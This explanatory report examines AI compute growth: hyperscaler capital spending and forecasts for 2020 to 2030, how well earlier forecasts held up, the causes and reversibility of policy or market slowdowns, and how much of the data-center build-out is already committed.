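# Pauses and market slowdowns in AI compute growth: how long they last and whether they can be reversed

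## What is being slowed, and what would it mean to reverse it?

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train AI models, run experiments and serve users. Its growth has driven much of the progress in AI since 2020. That growth requires a lot of capital expenditure, or capex, which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centers, chips and power equipment. The chief hyperscalers, the largest owners of cloud data centers, are Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* reports that these five companies spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in a single quarter of 2026, up from $105.8 billion a year earlier.

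Growth in AI compute can slow because governments restrict it by law, developers hold back, investors withdraw their money, or chips or electricity run short. Some slowdowns last until somebody with authority ends them, while others fade once building is profitable again. Ending a slowdown does not restore what was lost, because a company may be free to build but still need a site, a loan and a year or two for construction.

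### From spending to more capable models

Hyperscalers spend their capex on chips and on the buildings, cooling and power supply that the chips need. According to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to roughly 20 million Nvidia H100s (a common AI chip used as the unit of measurement) by the end of 2025. Because chips take time to install, only about 16 million of these H100 equivalents were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold as of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts of electricity, including servers, networking and cooling.

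OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent this capacity, while Google and Meta mostly own theirs. Each developer divides its compute between inference (running finished models for users) and research and development (R&D). *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, a post by the blogger felipecalerof, says that the final training run that produces a new model takes only about a tenth of R&D compute, but warns that this figure rests mainly on one estimate for one company in one year. Much of the rest goes to experiments, where researchers find most algorithmic improvements (ways to get the same capability from less compute). Extra compute therefore makes models more capable through both larger training runs and more experiments. Better models then earn revenue and attract investment, which pays for more chips. *Cruxes for overhang*, a post by the research group AI Impacts, lists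 several such feedbacks and judges that on balance they speed up progress.

A slowdown can start at any link of this chain and often spreads to others. In November 2026 the US government announced that companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil would need a license to buy advanced AI chips from American manufacturers. The rule concerns chips, but The Straits Times' *Billions in data centre deals grind to halt after AI chip curbs* describes lenders delaying or dropping loans for Asian data centers that serve Chinese customers. Construction delays can also reduce spending. ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026) reports that Microsoft lowered its capex forecast for the year by $5 billion after delays at neoclouds, which rent out specialized AI computing capacity and usually borrow heavily to do so.

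The leading developers still have room to increase their share of the world's AI compute, though. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-supplied developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta) probably had less than half of it at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year, while the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025. If the two leading developers held a fifth of the total and kept outgrowing it at that rate, they would double their share in two and a half years and hold some 80% within five. Until that room ran out, they could offset a slower build-out by taking a larger share of it. Data-center construction may therefore slow well before AI progress does.

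Growth in AI compute can slow while the amount added each quarter keeps rising. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions of AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. J.P. Morgan expects a similar pattern in spending. According to CNA's *Dell, HPE results to put AI demand to the test*, it forecasts nearly $1.4 trillion of AI capex in 2027, almost double the 2026 level, with growth rates slowing materially from 2028.

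Total compute keeps growing even when spending on it stops growing. Suppose buyers add 2 units of chips in a year, tripling the stock from 1 to 3. If they keep adding 2 a year, the stock reaches 5 and then 7. Yearly growth falls from 200% to 67% and then to 40%, even though spending has not fallen. In practice, the same money would buy more compute each year, since AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective annually.

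### Four causes

A policy-imposed pause is a stop or limit that a government sets by order, statute, ballot measure or treaty. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten US states considered 41 local measures on data centers and favored new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. Many of these measures apply only to large projects, such as those that draw more than 25 megawatts. US Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, is far broader and would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers anywhere in the country.

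A voluntary pause is one that a developer imposes on itself and can end on its own. The open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* of March 2023, which Sanders quotes in his bill, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Its signatories added that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange the pause quickly. The laboratories could not have ended such a moratorium themselves.

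Weak returns, expensive financing or low demand can cause a market-driven slowdown, in which investment growth falls without any legal limit. Signs of such pressure appeared in late 2026. Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* reported a yield of almost 18% on bonds of CoreWeave, a large neocloud, and a 7.2% fall in the shares of Dell, a server maker, on a day when it had raised its forecasts. Falling share prices and expensive borrowing make a fall in investment more likely, though they don't show that one has begun. In a November survey that PYMNTS cites, 52% of fund managers expected at least one AI hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital spending within six months.

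Physical shortages can slow growth in AI compute even without a law or a loss of confidence. For example, Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* reports that buyers have already reserved almost all AI memory for 2027 and 2028.

In practice these causes overlap, and people disagree about which of them are at work. When US stocks lost some $3 trillion in November 2026, President Trump blamed the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, reply that AI stocks had already fallen sharply in October. They cite an estimate by the research firm Gartner that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. The October losses suggest that the elections did not start the fall, but they may still have contributed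 to it, since Reuters found that they had added to investors' worries. Forecasts can also reflect several causes at once. The research firm SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of spending on AI chips in 2030 to $923 billion, and EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) names slower revenue growth at the laboratories, tighter finance and delays to 5.8 gigawatts of US data-center capacity as reasons.

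### What happens if nobody acts

The cause of a pause matters for reversal mainly because it determines what happens if nobody acts. A policy-locked pause is one imposed by policy that continues until someone with authority ends it. Sanders's bill is a clear example. It would bar anyone from starting or continuing work on AI data centers until Congress had passed laws on the safety of AI products, on sharing the economic gains with workers, and on the effects of data centers on utility bills, the environment and local communities. Those laws would also have to include a provision that "expressly terminates the moratorium", so the moratorium would continue if Congress were too divided or busy to pass them. The bill is not law, and WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) describes it as unlikely to advance in either chamber.

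A market-driven slowdown, by contrast, can end without a vote or agreement. Each firm can build a new data center once it expects a profit and can raise the money, and growth resumes when enough firms do so. Firms revisit this decision often. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors who are unsure of the returns will scale up in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and look at the results before they pay for the next step. At each step they can decide to stop or, after a slump, to start again.

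A market slowdown can reverse without anyone authorizing it, and share prices reverse the fastest. In September 2026, AI and chip stocks fell worldwide after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development and other industry leaders agreed. Chip stocks recovered within about a week, according to Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026). Spending takes far longer to reverse.

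The default shows who must act, but not how long the slowdown will last. A slump can last for years if returns stay poor, and a legislature can end even a locked pause quickly. AI Impacts lists several ways a legal ceiling on training compute might end: it expires without renewal, events satisfy a condition written into it, the government repeals it (perhaps out of fear of a foreign rival), or a court finds it illegal.

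Some policy-imposed pauses are not policy-locked, because they end by default. Some of the local measures of November 2026 lapse after a fixed period, such as 180 days, so building may resume unless somebody acts to prevent it. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that one Kansas measure bans, for ten years, data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and that only a public vote can undo the ban sooner. felipecalerof observes that a tax at a fixed rate slows companies less each year, because they will pay more for compute as AI becomes more useful, whereas a fixed cap does not loosen in this way.

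A slowdown's durability is how long it lasts under pressure to end it. The length written into a law is a poor measure of this, since a ten-year ban in a town where nobody wanted to build would last without facing any pressure. Who has the power to end a pause is probably a better guide, and The National Law Review notes that measures adopted by ballot can be more durable than ordinances.

### Lifting the restriction, rebuilding capacity, recovering progress

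A slowdown can be reversed in three senses, and achieving one does not guarantee the next. The authorities can lift the restriction, companies can restore the physical capacity that the slowdown prevented or destroyed, and AI progress can catch up to where it would have been without the slowdown.

How long the physical part takes depends on what was slowed. A developer could start a larger training run soon after a cap on run size ended, because the chips would already be installed. After a construction ban, the missing facilities would still have to be built. Epoch AI estimates that renting a modest number of chips takes almost no time, buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, and building a data center takes one to two years. A major upgrade of a chip factory takes about two years, and a new factory takes four to five. Some projects go faster (xAI built its Colossus data center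 in 122 days), and a construction ban might not stop every project, since state law in many places protects those already approved. Still, a government that lifted a long construction ban would wait a year or more for most of the new capacity.

A market slump has no restriction to lift, but it can leave the same gap in capacity. Either a pause or a slump may also cause hysteresis, meaning that its effects persist after it ends. felipecalerof suggests that several years of weak demand would slow the improvement of chips, because chip makers improve their products largely by making them in great numbers. Buyers who returned later would find worse chips than if demand had stayed strong.

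### Return to rate and return to level

Progress can recover from a slowdown in two standard ways. In a return to rate, growth resumes at its old speed, and the lost time is never made up. In a return to level, growth is faster than before until progress is back on the old trend line. AI Impacts uses both as simplified models of how a laboratory's capabilities might change after a pause, and says the truth is somewhere between them but doesn't claim to know where.

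An example shows how much they differ. Suppose a developer's compute starts at 1 and quadruples every year. OpenAI's compute grew at about this rate between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, rising from about 100,000 H100 equivalents to 400,000 and then 1.7 million, according to Epoch AI's estimates. Now suppose growth stops for the first year.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
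| Old trend, no pause | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| Return to rate (4x a year) | 1 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Return to level by year 3 (8x a year) | 1 | 1 | 8 | 64 |
| Slower growth after the pause (2x a year) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

With a return to rate, the developer stays one year behind the old trend, and its compute stays at a quarter of the trend level. To be back on the trend by year 3, it must grow its compute 64-fold in two years, or eightfold per year. A longer catch-up requires less growth each year. With *n* years to catch up after the one-year pause, the yearly growth factor is 4 raised to the power (*n* + 1)/*n*, which is 8 for two years and about 5.3 for five.

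The last row shows neither kind of return. Growth resumes after a one-year pause, but by year 3 the developer has only 4 units, which the old trend would have reached after one year. The developer is already two years behind, and each further year of doubling adds another six months to the delay.

The lasting effect of a pause also depends on whether purchases return to their old schedule or only to their old growth rate. Suppose a developer starts with 1 unit of compute and, on the old trend, would have bought 3 units in the first year, 12 in the second and 48 in the third. If it misses the first purchase but makes the other two on time, it has 61 units by the end of year 3, less than 5% below the 64 it would have had. The gap is small because most of a stock that quadruples yearly was bought in the past year. If purchases instead restart at 3 units in the second year and rise to 12 in the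 third, it has only 16. Which outcome occurs depends on whether the developer can go from buying nothing one year to buying 12 units the next, and whether lenders, chip factories and power companies can support that.

Capability need not follow compute exactly. AI Impacts points out that a very large training run goes better for a developer that did one a tenth of the size a year earlier, so developers may still lack some of the experience they missed even after the chips are back. But chips and algorithms may also keep improving during the pause and create an overhang, a gap between the AI that developers have built and the AI they could build with the available inputs.

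## How much compute spending is forecast, and how good have the forecasts been?

The largest US technology companies nearly doubled their capital expenditure in 2026. Most forecasters expect the total to pass $1 trillion in 2027 and to grow much more slowly in 2028. Several of them had also expected growth to slow in 2026, but it sped up.

### Spending from 2020 to 2026

The yearly totals below come from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. The consensus is the average of analysts' estimates. The changes are calculated from the rounded totals.

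| Year | Capex (billions of dollars) | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 97 | |
| 2021 | 131 | +35% |
| 2022 | 159 | +21% |
| 2023 | 154 | −3% |
| 2024 | 241 | +56% |
| 2025 | 416 | +73% |
| 2026 | 777 | +87% |
| 2027 (consensus) | about 1,100 | +42% |
| 2028 (consensus) | about 1,200 | +9% |
| 2029 (consensus) | about 1,100 | −8% |
| 2030 (consensus) | about 1,200 | +9% |

Before 2027, spending fell only in 2023, by about 3%. Vanguard labels the 2026 figure as actual, but part of it must be an estimate, because the companies have not yet reported the last quarter of that year.

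The companies' own plans show the same jump. For 2025, Amazon planned to spend $125 billion, Alphabet $91 billion to $93 billion and Meta up to $72 billion, according to the Swiss bank UBS in *Why the potential of AI increasingly depends on execution* (2025). For 2026, Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (2026).

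Published totals for 2026 differ widely, mostly because they count different companies. The July consensus for Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle was about $730 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez's total of $828 billion is an upper limit because it uses the top of each company's range. It leaves out Oracle but counts $88 billion from SpaceX, which now includes xAI. Without SpaceX, the total is $740 billion, close to the $750 billion in The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth*.

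Forecasts that cover more companies give higher totals. The research firm TrendForce puts 2026 capex at $957 billion for nine companies, four of them Chinese, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. UBS's figure of $1 trillion, reported in Asianet Newsable's *UBS Raises AI Spending Forecast To $1.4 Trillion In 2027*, covers the whole industry, including neoclouds, which account for about 8%. But it counts only AI capex, while the five-company consensus includes warehouses, offices and anything else the companies build, because they do not consistently disclose how much of their capex goes to AI.

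### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

In July 2026 UBS expected hyperscalers to raise their capex by 76% in 2026, 25% in 2027 and only 6% in 2028, according to Masoni (2026), in *Analysis-Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*. By November it forecast AI capex of $1.4 trillion in 2027 and $1.5 trillion in 2028. These totals are much higher and cover more companies, but they still imply growth of only about 7% in 2028. UBS's chief economist, Arend Kapteyn, has a higher forecast for 2027, expecting hyperscalers alone to spend $1.75 trillion, as 黃 reports in *瑞銀︰人工智能AI基建續撐2027全球增長*.

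Morgan Stanley also expects growth to slow. In July it raised its spending estimates for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX by about a tenth, to $1.2 trillion in 2027 and $1.4 trillion in 2028, 莊 reports in *大摩看好AI軍備競賽*. E*TRADE, Morgan Stanley's brokerage, puts spending at nearly $800 billion for 2026. After the midterm elections the bank kept its forecast of $1.6 trillion for 2028 and $1.8 trillion for 2029, according to ANI's *Morgan Stanley retains USD 3.4 trillion AI spending forecast*, though these totals may cover a different set of companies.

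The elections did lead Dan Ives, a usually optimistic technology analyst, to move his forecast for the peak in capex growth from 2028 or 2029 to 2027, Oreskovic (2026) reports in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*. Ives still thinks spending will easily pass $1 trillion in 2027. That figure covers Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, according to Asianet Newsable's *Dan Ives Sees Cash Flow Rebound In MSFT, META, GOOGL, AMZN*.

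JPMorgan's strategists forecast the sharpest change of pace, with AI capex nearly doubling in 2027 and then leveling off (Bloomberg, *JPMorgan Sees $450 Billion AI Debt Blitz in 2027 Before Plateau*). They expect the industry to spend $7 trillion on data centers from 2027 through 2031, an average of $1.4 trillion a year. Because they also forecast $1.4 trillion for 2027 alone, their figures leave little room for growth after that year.

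| Forecaster (2026) | What the total counts | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBS, July | Hyperscalers | $673B | about $840B | about $890B | Masoni |
| Morgan Stanley, July | Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, SpaceX | nearly $800B | $1.2T | $1.4T | 莊; E*TRADE |
| TrendForce, October | Nine US and Chinese cloud companies | $957B | over $1.5T | | Telecompaper |
| UBS, November | All AI capex | $1.0T | $1.4T | $1.5T | Asianet Newsable |
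| Dan Ives, November | Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta | | over $1T | slower growth | Oreskovic |
| Morgan Stanley, November | Hyperscalers | | | $1.6T | ANI |
| Goldman Sachs, November | Hyperscalers' AI capex | about $800B | $1.2T | | Bloomberg |
| JPMorgan, November | All AI-related capex | | $1.4T | about level | Bloomberg |
| Moody's, November | Five hyperscalers and CoreWeave | over $800B | over $1T | | Key4biz |

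Forecasts for spending growth in 2027 range from about 25%, by the London research firm Entext, to nearly 100%, by JPMorgan. The forecasts for 2028 are closer together, and every forecaster in the table expects much slower growth that year than in 2026.

A few people expect less. Stephanie Link of the investment firm Hightower had projected $7 trillion of data-center spending by 2030, but in November she suggested it might be $3 trillion to $4 trillion, as Thoelcke reports in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (2026). That is $750 billion to $1 trillion a year over four years, so spending would barely grow from its 2026 level and might fall.

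Economists at Capital Economics also think investment will ease, because companies would need about $2 trillion of yearly AI revenue by the early 2030s to justify it. In CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth*, the firm's Vicky Redwood estimates what would happen to US growth if AI spending fell by 10% a year. *算力狂欢的"倒计时"，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近* (文, 2026) presents the same 10% fall as a prediction for 2028. The CBS version is probably closer to what she meant, because it presents the fall as hypothetical.

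### How earlier forecasts turned out

In November 2025, Chalfin and Pugh (2025) of the research firm CreditSights predicted in *Hyperscaler Capex 2026 Estimates* that the top five hyperscalers would spend about $602 billion in 2026, 36% more than in 2025. According to بيترز in *استمرار التشاؤم تجاه أسهم الذكاء الاصطناعي غير مبرر*, five large US companies will probably spend about $800 billion. If these are the same five companies, their spending would grow by about 80%, more than twice the predicted rate.

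Other forecasters did worse. In January 2026, analysts' consensus forecast for that year's spending by Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle was about $485 billion, and by July they had raised it by half. The rating agency Moody's began the year expecting $500 billion from the same five companies and CoreWeave, according to Capacity (2026). Moody's raised its forecast to about $785 billion by July, as Webull reports, and to more than $800 billion by November. In the same period, it raised its 2027 forecast from $600 billion to over $1 trillion. Capacity describes Moody's January figures as investment in data centers, so they may leave out some spending that the later figures include.

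Longer-range forecasts have been too low, with spending running years ahead of them. UBS estimated 2025 AI capex at $423 billion, more than 25% above its first projection for 2027. In November 2025 it forecast $1.3 trillion by 2030, and a year later it expected more than that in 2027. Part of the increase may come from counting more kinds of spending, since UBS also raised its 2025 figure to $506 billion. An older forecast, which TechRadar attributes to Morgan Stanley, was that US cloud companies would spend $1.15 trillion from 2025 to 2027. By Vanguard's figures, they spent that much in 2025 and 2026 alone.

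All of these forecasts were too low, but their errors are not independent. They all concern one boom, and whatever surprised one analyst in 2026 surprised the others too. Forecasts would also tend to be too low right up to a peak, so these errors cannot show that the prediction of a slowdown in 2028 is wrong.

Higher prices also explain part of the surprise. UBS attributes about 60% of the rise in AI capex in 2026 to memory chips, mainly because they became so much more expensive, as 潘 reports in *瑞银上调AI资本支出预测*. Analysts who correctly predicted the number of data centers would still have underestimated spending.

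The errors may now be shrinking. Peters writes that capex in the third quarter of 2026 came in below analysts' forecasts at three of the largest hyperscalers. Analysts were still raising their estimates for the next twelve months, but by less than at any time since the end of 2023. This evidence covers only one quarter, and other forecasts were still rising. In October, for example, TrendForce raised its growth forecast for 2027 from 50% to 60%.

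### Where the forecasts come from

Most forecasts start from company guidance, the spending plans that companies announce with their results. Analysts add up these plans and estimate spending for later years. Guidance is useful for the months ahead, but much of it covers only the current year. When Amazon and Alphabet repeated their 2026 plans at the end of October, analysts learned little about 2028. Professional investors also make estimates, and in July theirs for 2027 were well above the analysts', according to a fund manager whom Masoni interviewed.

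Some forecasters ask how much the companies can afford. Khaleej Times reports that analysts expected the five largest to take in about $340 billion more cash from operations in 2027 than in 2025, and to spend $534 billion more on capex. The companies would soon have to slow down if they couldn't also borrow, lease and sell shares. Oracle spent $55.7 billion in its last fiscal year, when its operating cash flow was $32 billion. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecasts record spending despite negative free cash flow at the six largest hyperscalers in both 2026 and 2027.

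Weak cash flow therefore does not cap spending by itself, but it gives lenders and shareholders more say in it. JPMorgan thinks debt markets are nearing the limit of what they can supply. It expects the industry to need $2.9 trillion of equity over the next five years, largely from the companies' own cash flow. If JPMorgan is right, spending will depend more on cash flow in 2028 than it did in 2026.

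Another method is to assume that spending will grow at the same rate as the year before. On Vanguard's figures, repeating the 73% growth of 2025 would have given a forecast of about $720 billion for 2026. That is only 8% below the total of $777 billion, and much closer than the professional forecasts of the previous winter. The same method would have been 9% too low for 2025. It does badly when growth speeds up or slows down sharply, and would have been about 25% too high for 2023 and almost 40% too low for 2024. Repeating the 87% growth of 2026 gives about $1.45 trillion for 2027, close to JPMorgan's forecast, and $2.7 trillion for 2028, far above any figure in the table.

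Forecasters can also start from what the industry can physically build. Morgan Stanley estimates how many gigawatts each company will bring into service and what each gigawatt will cost. It puts the cost at about $35 billion per gigawatt with Nvidia's GB200 systems and about $49 billion with the newer Vera Rubin systems. JPMorgan forecasts 151 gigawatts for $7 trillion, or about $46 billion per gigawatt, which roughly agrees with Morgan Stanley's estimates. Morgan Stanley also finds that a data center can now take up to three years from groundbreaking to opening. Epoch AI argues that lead times will slow compute growth, because larger projects take longer and investors wait to see results.

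Physical limits hold back computing capacity more reliably than they hold back spending. When buyers compete for scarce memory or electrical equipment, prices rise, so the same data center costs more. Morgan Stanley raised its capex forecasts in July partly because of shortages.

UBS says it would expect a turning point if revenue growth at the AI laboratories slowed sharply, customers used less of the available cloud capacity, or cheaper AI failed to attract enough extra use. It would also revisit its forecasts if more efficient algorithms sharply cut the need for compute, or if larger investments stopped producing better models.

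### Slower growth and falling spending

Ives expects the growth rate to peak in 2027, so spending would still rise in 2028, but by a smaller percentage. Even a 25% rise on $1.2 trillion would add $300 billion, more than the hyperscalers spent in 2024.

Yearly totals can also rise after spending has stopped growing. PYMNTS counted $230.4 billion of spending by the five largest hyperscalers in their latest quarter. If they spent that much in every quarter of 2027, their total would be about $920 billion, some 15% above a 2026 total of $800 billion, even though spending would have stopped growing in late 2026. Quarterly figures would show the change much sooner. JPMorgan expects a quarter in late 2027 or early 2028 when the outlook for the next quarter's spending is "basically flat".

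### Dollars and computing power

Epoch AI's growth rates allow a rough conversion from dollars into compute. If the computing capacity added each year is 2.5 times the previous year's, and each dollar buys about 30% more capacity every year, spending on chips must grow about 1.9-fold a year (2.5 divided by 1.3), or roughly 90%. This is close to the 87% growth in Vanguard's total for 2026.

If chips keep improving at that pace, a 25% rise in spending would let companies add about 1.6 times as much computing capacity as the year before, and flat spending would let them add 1.3 times as much. Spending would have to fall by more than about 23% before they added less than the year before.

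Expensive memory could make this calculation wrong. UBS expects spending on memory for AI to rise from $71 billion in 2025 to $367 billion in 2026 and $923 billion in 2027. It expects all other AI capex combined to fall 17%, from $631 billion in 2026 to $525 billion in 2027. Total AI capex would still reach a record in 2027, but only because of memory, and compute would grow much more slowly than you would expect from total spending.

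UBS's estimate that memory will make up 64% of AI capex in 2027 is hard to reconcile with Morgan Stanley's, which puts memory at about 25% of the cost of a Vera Rubin rack, before counting the building and power supply. When Morgan Stanley made its estimate in July, UBS thought memory prices could rise by 30% to 40% in the third quarter alone, but an increase of that size would close only a small part of the gap. Morgan Stanley also expects the computing capacity of its five companies to grow from about 30 gigawatts in 2025 to 117 gigawatts in 2028, or about 57% a year. The two banks' spending forecasts look similar, but how much compute that spending buys in 2027 depends heavily on which bank is closer on memory.

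A single AI developer's compute tracks industry spending even less closely. OpenAI's stock of compute, on which its training compute depends, grew much faster between 2023 and 2025 than hyperscalers' capex did. OpenAI's spending plans are also hard to add to the totals above. IEEE ComSoc (2025) reports that OpenAI had intended to spend $1.4 trillion on data centers, in addition to the hyperscalers' plans. But OpenAI rents most of its compute, so a simple sum would count some facilities twice, once when the owner builds them and again when OpenAI pays to use them.

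Companies also spend money on compute before it becomes available. Morgan Stanley's analysts estimate that at least half of what Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spend in 2026 will take effect in 2027 or later, according to Mreža's *Google, Amazon, Meta i Microsoft mogli bi dodati do 34 GW*. For Google, the share is about a tenth, so a spending cut would affect its computing capacity sooner than the other three companies'.

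Delays can slow compute growth even when nobody cuts spending. After the elections, Morgan Stanley shifted 20% of the data-center capacity it had forecast for 2028 into 2029. It now expects the world's capacity to grow by 9% in 2028 and 20% in 2029, but it left its spending forecasts for both years unchanged.

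## How much of the build-out is already committed?

Companies have paid for, started building or signed contracts for a large amount of AI computing capacity that is not yet running. The committed-trajectory argument is that this capacity will keep compute growing for years, whatever governments, developers or investors decide now. Reuters' *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (2026) made part of the case in August, reporting that Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, Amazon and Alphabet had promised to pay about $1.09 trillion under leases that had not yet begun, and concluding that a substantial part of their AI spending was already locked in.

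The argument holds up well for 2027 and less well for each year after that. It supports only the claim that the stock of compute will keep growing, and the stock could do so while falling far behind its old trend.

### The parallel with committed emissions

Climate researchers make the same kind of argument. *Future CO2 Emissions and Climate Change from Existing Energy Infrastructure* (Davis, Caldeira and Matthews, 2010) estimates that the world's existing power plants, cars and other fossil-fuel devices would emit 496 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over the rest of their lives, between 2010 and 2060, with a range of 282 billion to 701 billion. That would bring average warming to about 1.3°C above the pre-industrial level. Climate Central describes these emissions as virtually guaranteed until the devices reach the end of their lives.

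"Virtually guaranteed" holds only if owners keep running every device until it wears out. A government could close a coal plant or shut down chips early, so committed emissions and committed compute are what to expect if no one intervenes, and the actual amounts could be lower.

Davis and his colleagues found that the sources of the most threatening emissions "have yet to be built", and they did not conclude that it was too late to act. To argue that it is too late for a pause in AI, you would have to show that most of the compute that matters will come from chips already bought or ordered.

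Such estimates also go out of date as construction continues. Nine years later, Tong and colleagues (2019) reached a much gloomier conclusion in *Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5C target*, which also considered proposed power plants, many of them already under construction. Commitments to AI compute are growing far faster than commitments to coal ever did, so a count from early 2026 is already of little use.

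The parallel is weaker on lifetimes. A power plant can run for decades and a chip for perhaps five years, so a commitment to compute lasts for much less time. But carbon dioxide stays in the air after a plant closes, and AI developers similarly keep the models and algorithms they made with chips they have since scrapped.

### What happens to the stock when purchases stop

An example shows how much growth the existing stock and orders can guarantee. Suppose every chip lasts exactly five years, and buyers added 6.25, 12.5, 25, 50 and 100 units of compute in successive years over the past five. The stock is then 193.75 units, and more than half of it is less than a year old.

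If purchases stay at 100 units next year, the oldest 6.25 units retire and the stock grows by 48%. If purchases stop, the stock falls by 3%, to 187.5 units.

| Years from now | Purchases keep doubling | Purchases stay at 100 | Purchases of 100, then 50, then none | Purchases stop now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 193.75 | 193.75 | 193.75 | 193.75 |
| 1 | 387.5 | 287.5 | 287.5 | 187.5 |
| 2 | 775 | 375 | 325 | 175 |
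| 3 | 1,550 | 450 | 300 | 150 |
| 4 | 3,100 | 500 | 250 | 100 |
| 5 | 6,200 | 500 | 150 | 0 |

Buyers could cut their purchases by 94% next year, to 6.25 units, and the stock would still stay level, because a stock that has been doubling contains very few old chips. But retirements double each year, so buyers would then have to double their purchases each year to keep the stock level.

The case in the fourth column is the closest to the committed-trajectory argument. Buyers have contracts for 100 units next year and 50 the year after, and they never sign another. The stock still grows by 68% in two years, to 325 units, and remains above today's level after four years. On the old trend, it would have reached 775 units in two years. Existing contracts can therefore keep compute growing after new orders stop completely, but the halt can still leave the stock at less than half of what the trend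 would have produced.

The result depends on how long chips last. If they last three years, the stock starts at 175 units, falls by 14% in the first year without purchases and is gone after three. Owners have some choice over how long they keep chips, and old ones are worth keeping when compute is scarce. IREN, a neocloud, said in November 2026 that it had signed new contracts for H100 chips, which Nvidia launched in 2022, at double the original price, according to Benzinga's *IREN Q1 2027 Earnings Call Transcript*. An owner that is short of electricity may still scrap old chips early, because newer ones do more work with the same power. But if purchases stopped, there would be no newer chips to replace them with, and owners would probably run the old ones for as long as they worked, so the stock would decline more slowly than in the last column.

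### How firm the commitments are

Capital's *Giganții tehnologici au angajat peste 3.000 de miliarde de dolari*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the five main hyperscalers have $3.2 trillion in future commitments ($1.3 trillion in leases and $1.9 trillion in other purchases). Not all of this is for AI compute. For example, Alphabet's and Amazon's commitments include content licenses, and Meta's include consumer hardware.

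Totals that cover more companies may count the same equipment twice. The Wall Street Journal found about $3 trillion of commitments at nine companies in August, according to 金融界's *9家科技巨头背后还有3万亿美元“隐藏账单”* (2026), but the nine include the chip designers Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD. If a hyperscaler orders a chip from Nvidia, and Nvidia orders the parts for it, the total may include both orders. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley counted $1.7 trillion in purchase commitments, but this total may also double count equipment because it adds Nvidia and Broadcom to the five hyperscalers.

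These sums also include both commitments that a company can hardly escape and others it could drop at modest cost. The table below ranks them roughly from hardest to easiest to undo.

| Commitment | What a company must do to undo it |
|---|---|
| Running chips | Switch off equipment that it has already paid for |
| Half-built sites and uninstalled equipment | Write off most of the money, or sell to another builder |
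| Take-or-pay energy contracts | Pay for the minimum quantity anyway, or pay a termination fee |
| Non-cancelable purchases | Settle with the supplier, resell the goods or default |
| Leases that have not begun | Buy out the landlord or find another tenant |
| Cancelable purchase orders | Cancel, sometimes for a fee |
| Announced plans | Announce a different plan |

If demand fell, owners would rarely save money by switching off chips that are already running, because prices would have to fall very far before they no longer covered the running costs. IREN reported a gross margin of 86% on its AI cloud, which suggests that running the chips costs little compared with what customers pay.

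Alphabet (2026) reported $122.8 billion of assets not yet in service at the end of June, up from $78.6 billion six months earlier. *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026) puts the figure at $145.3 billion by the end of September. That is more than Alphabet's capex in the first nine months of the year. Most of these assets are technical infrastructure still in construction or assembly, so Alphabet's compute would keep growing for a while even if the company bought nothing more.

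Alphabet has take-or-pay energy contracts, which require it to pay for a minimum quantity of energy whether or not it uses that much. Its obligations under these contracts run to 2054, and the contracts generally include "substantive termination fees". They make it expensive to leave a data center idle, but they don't oblige Alphabet to put chips in it.

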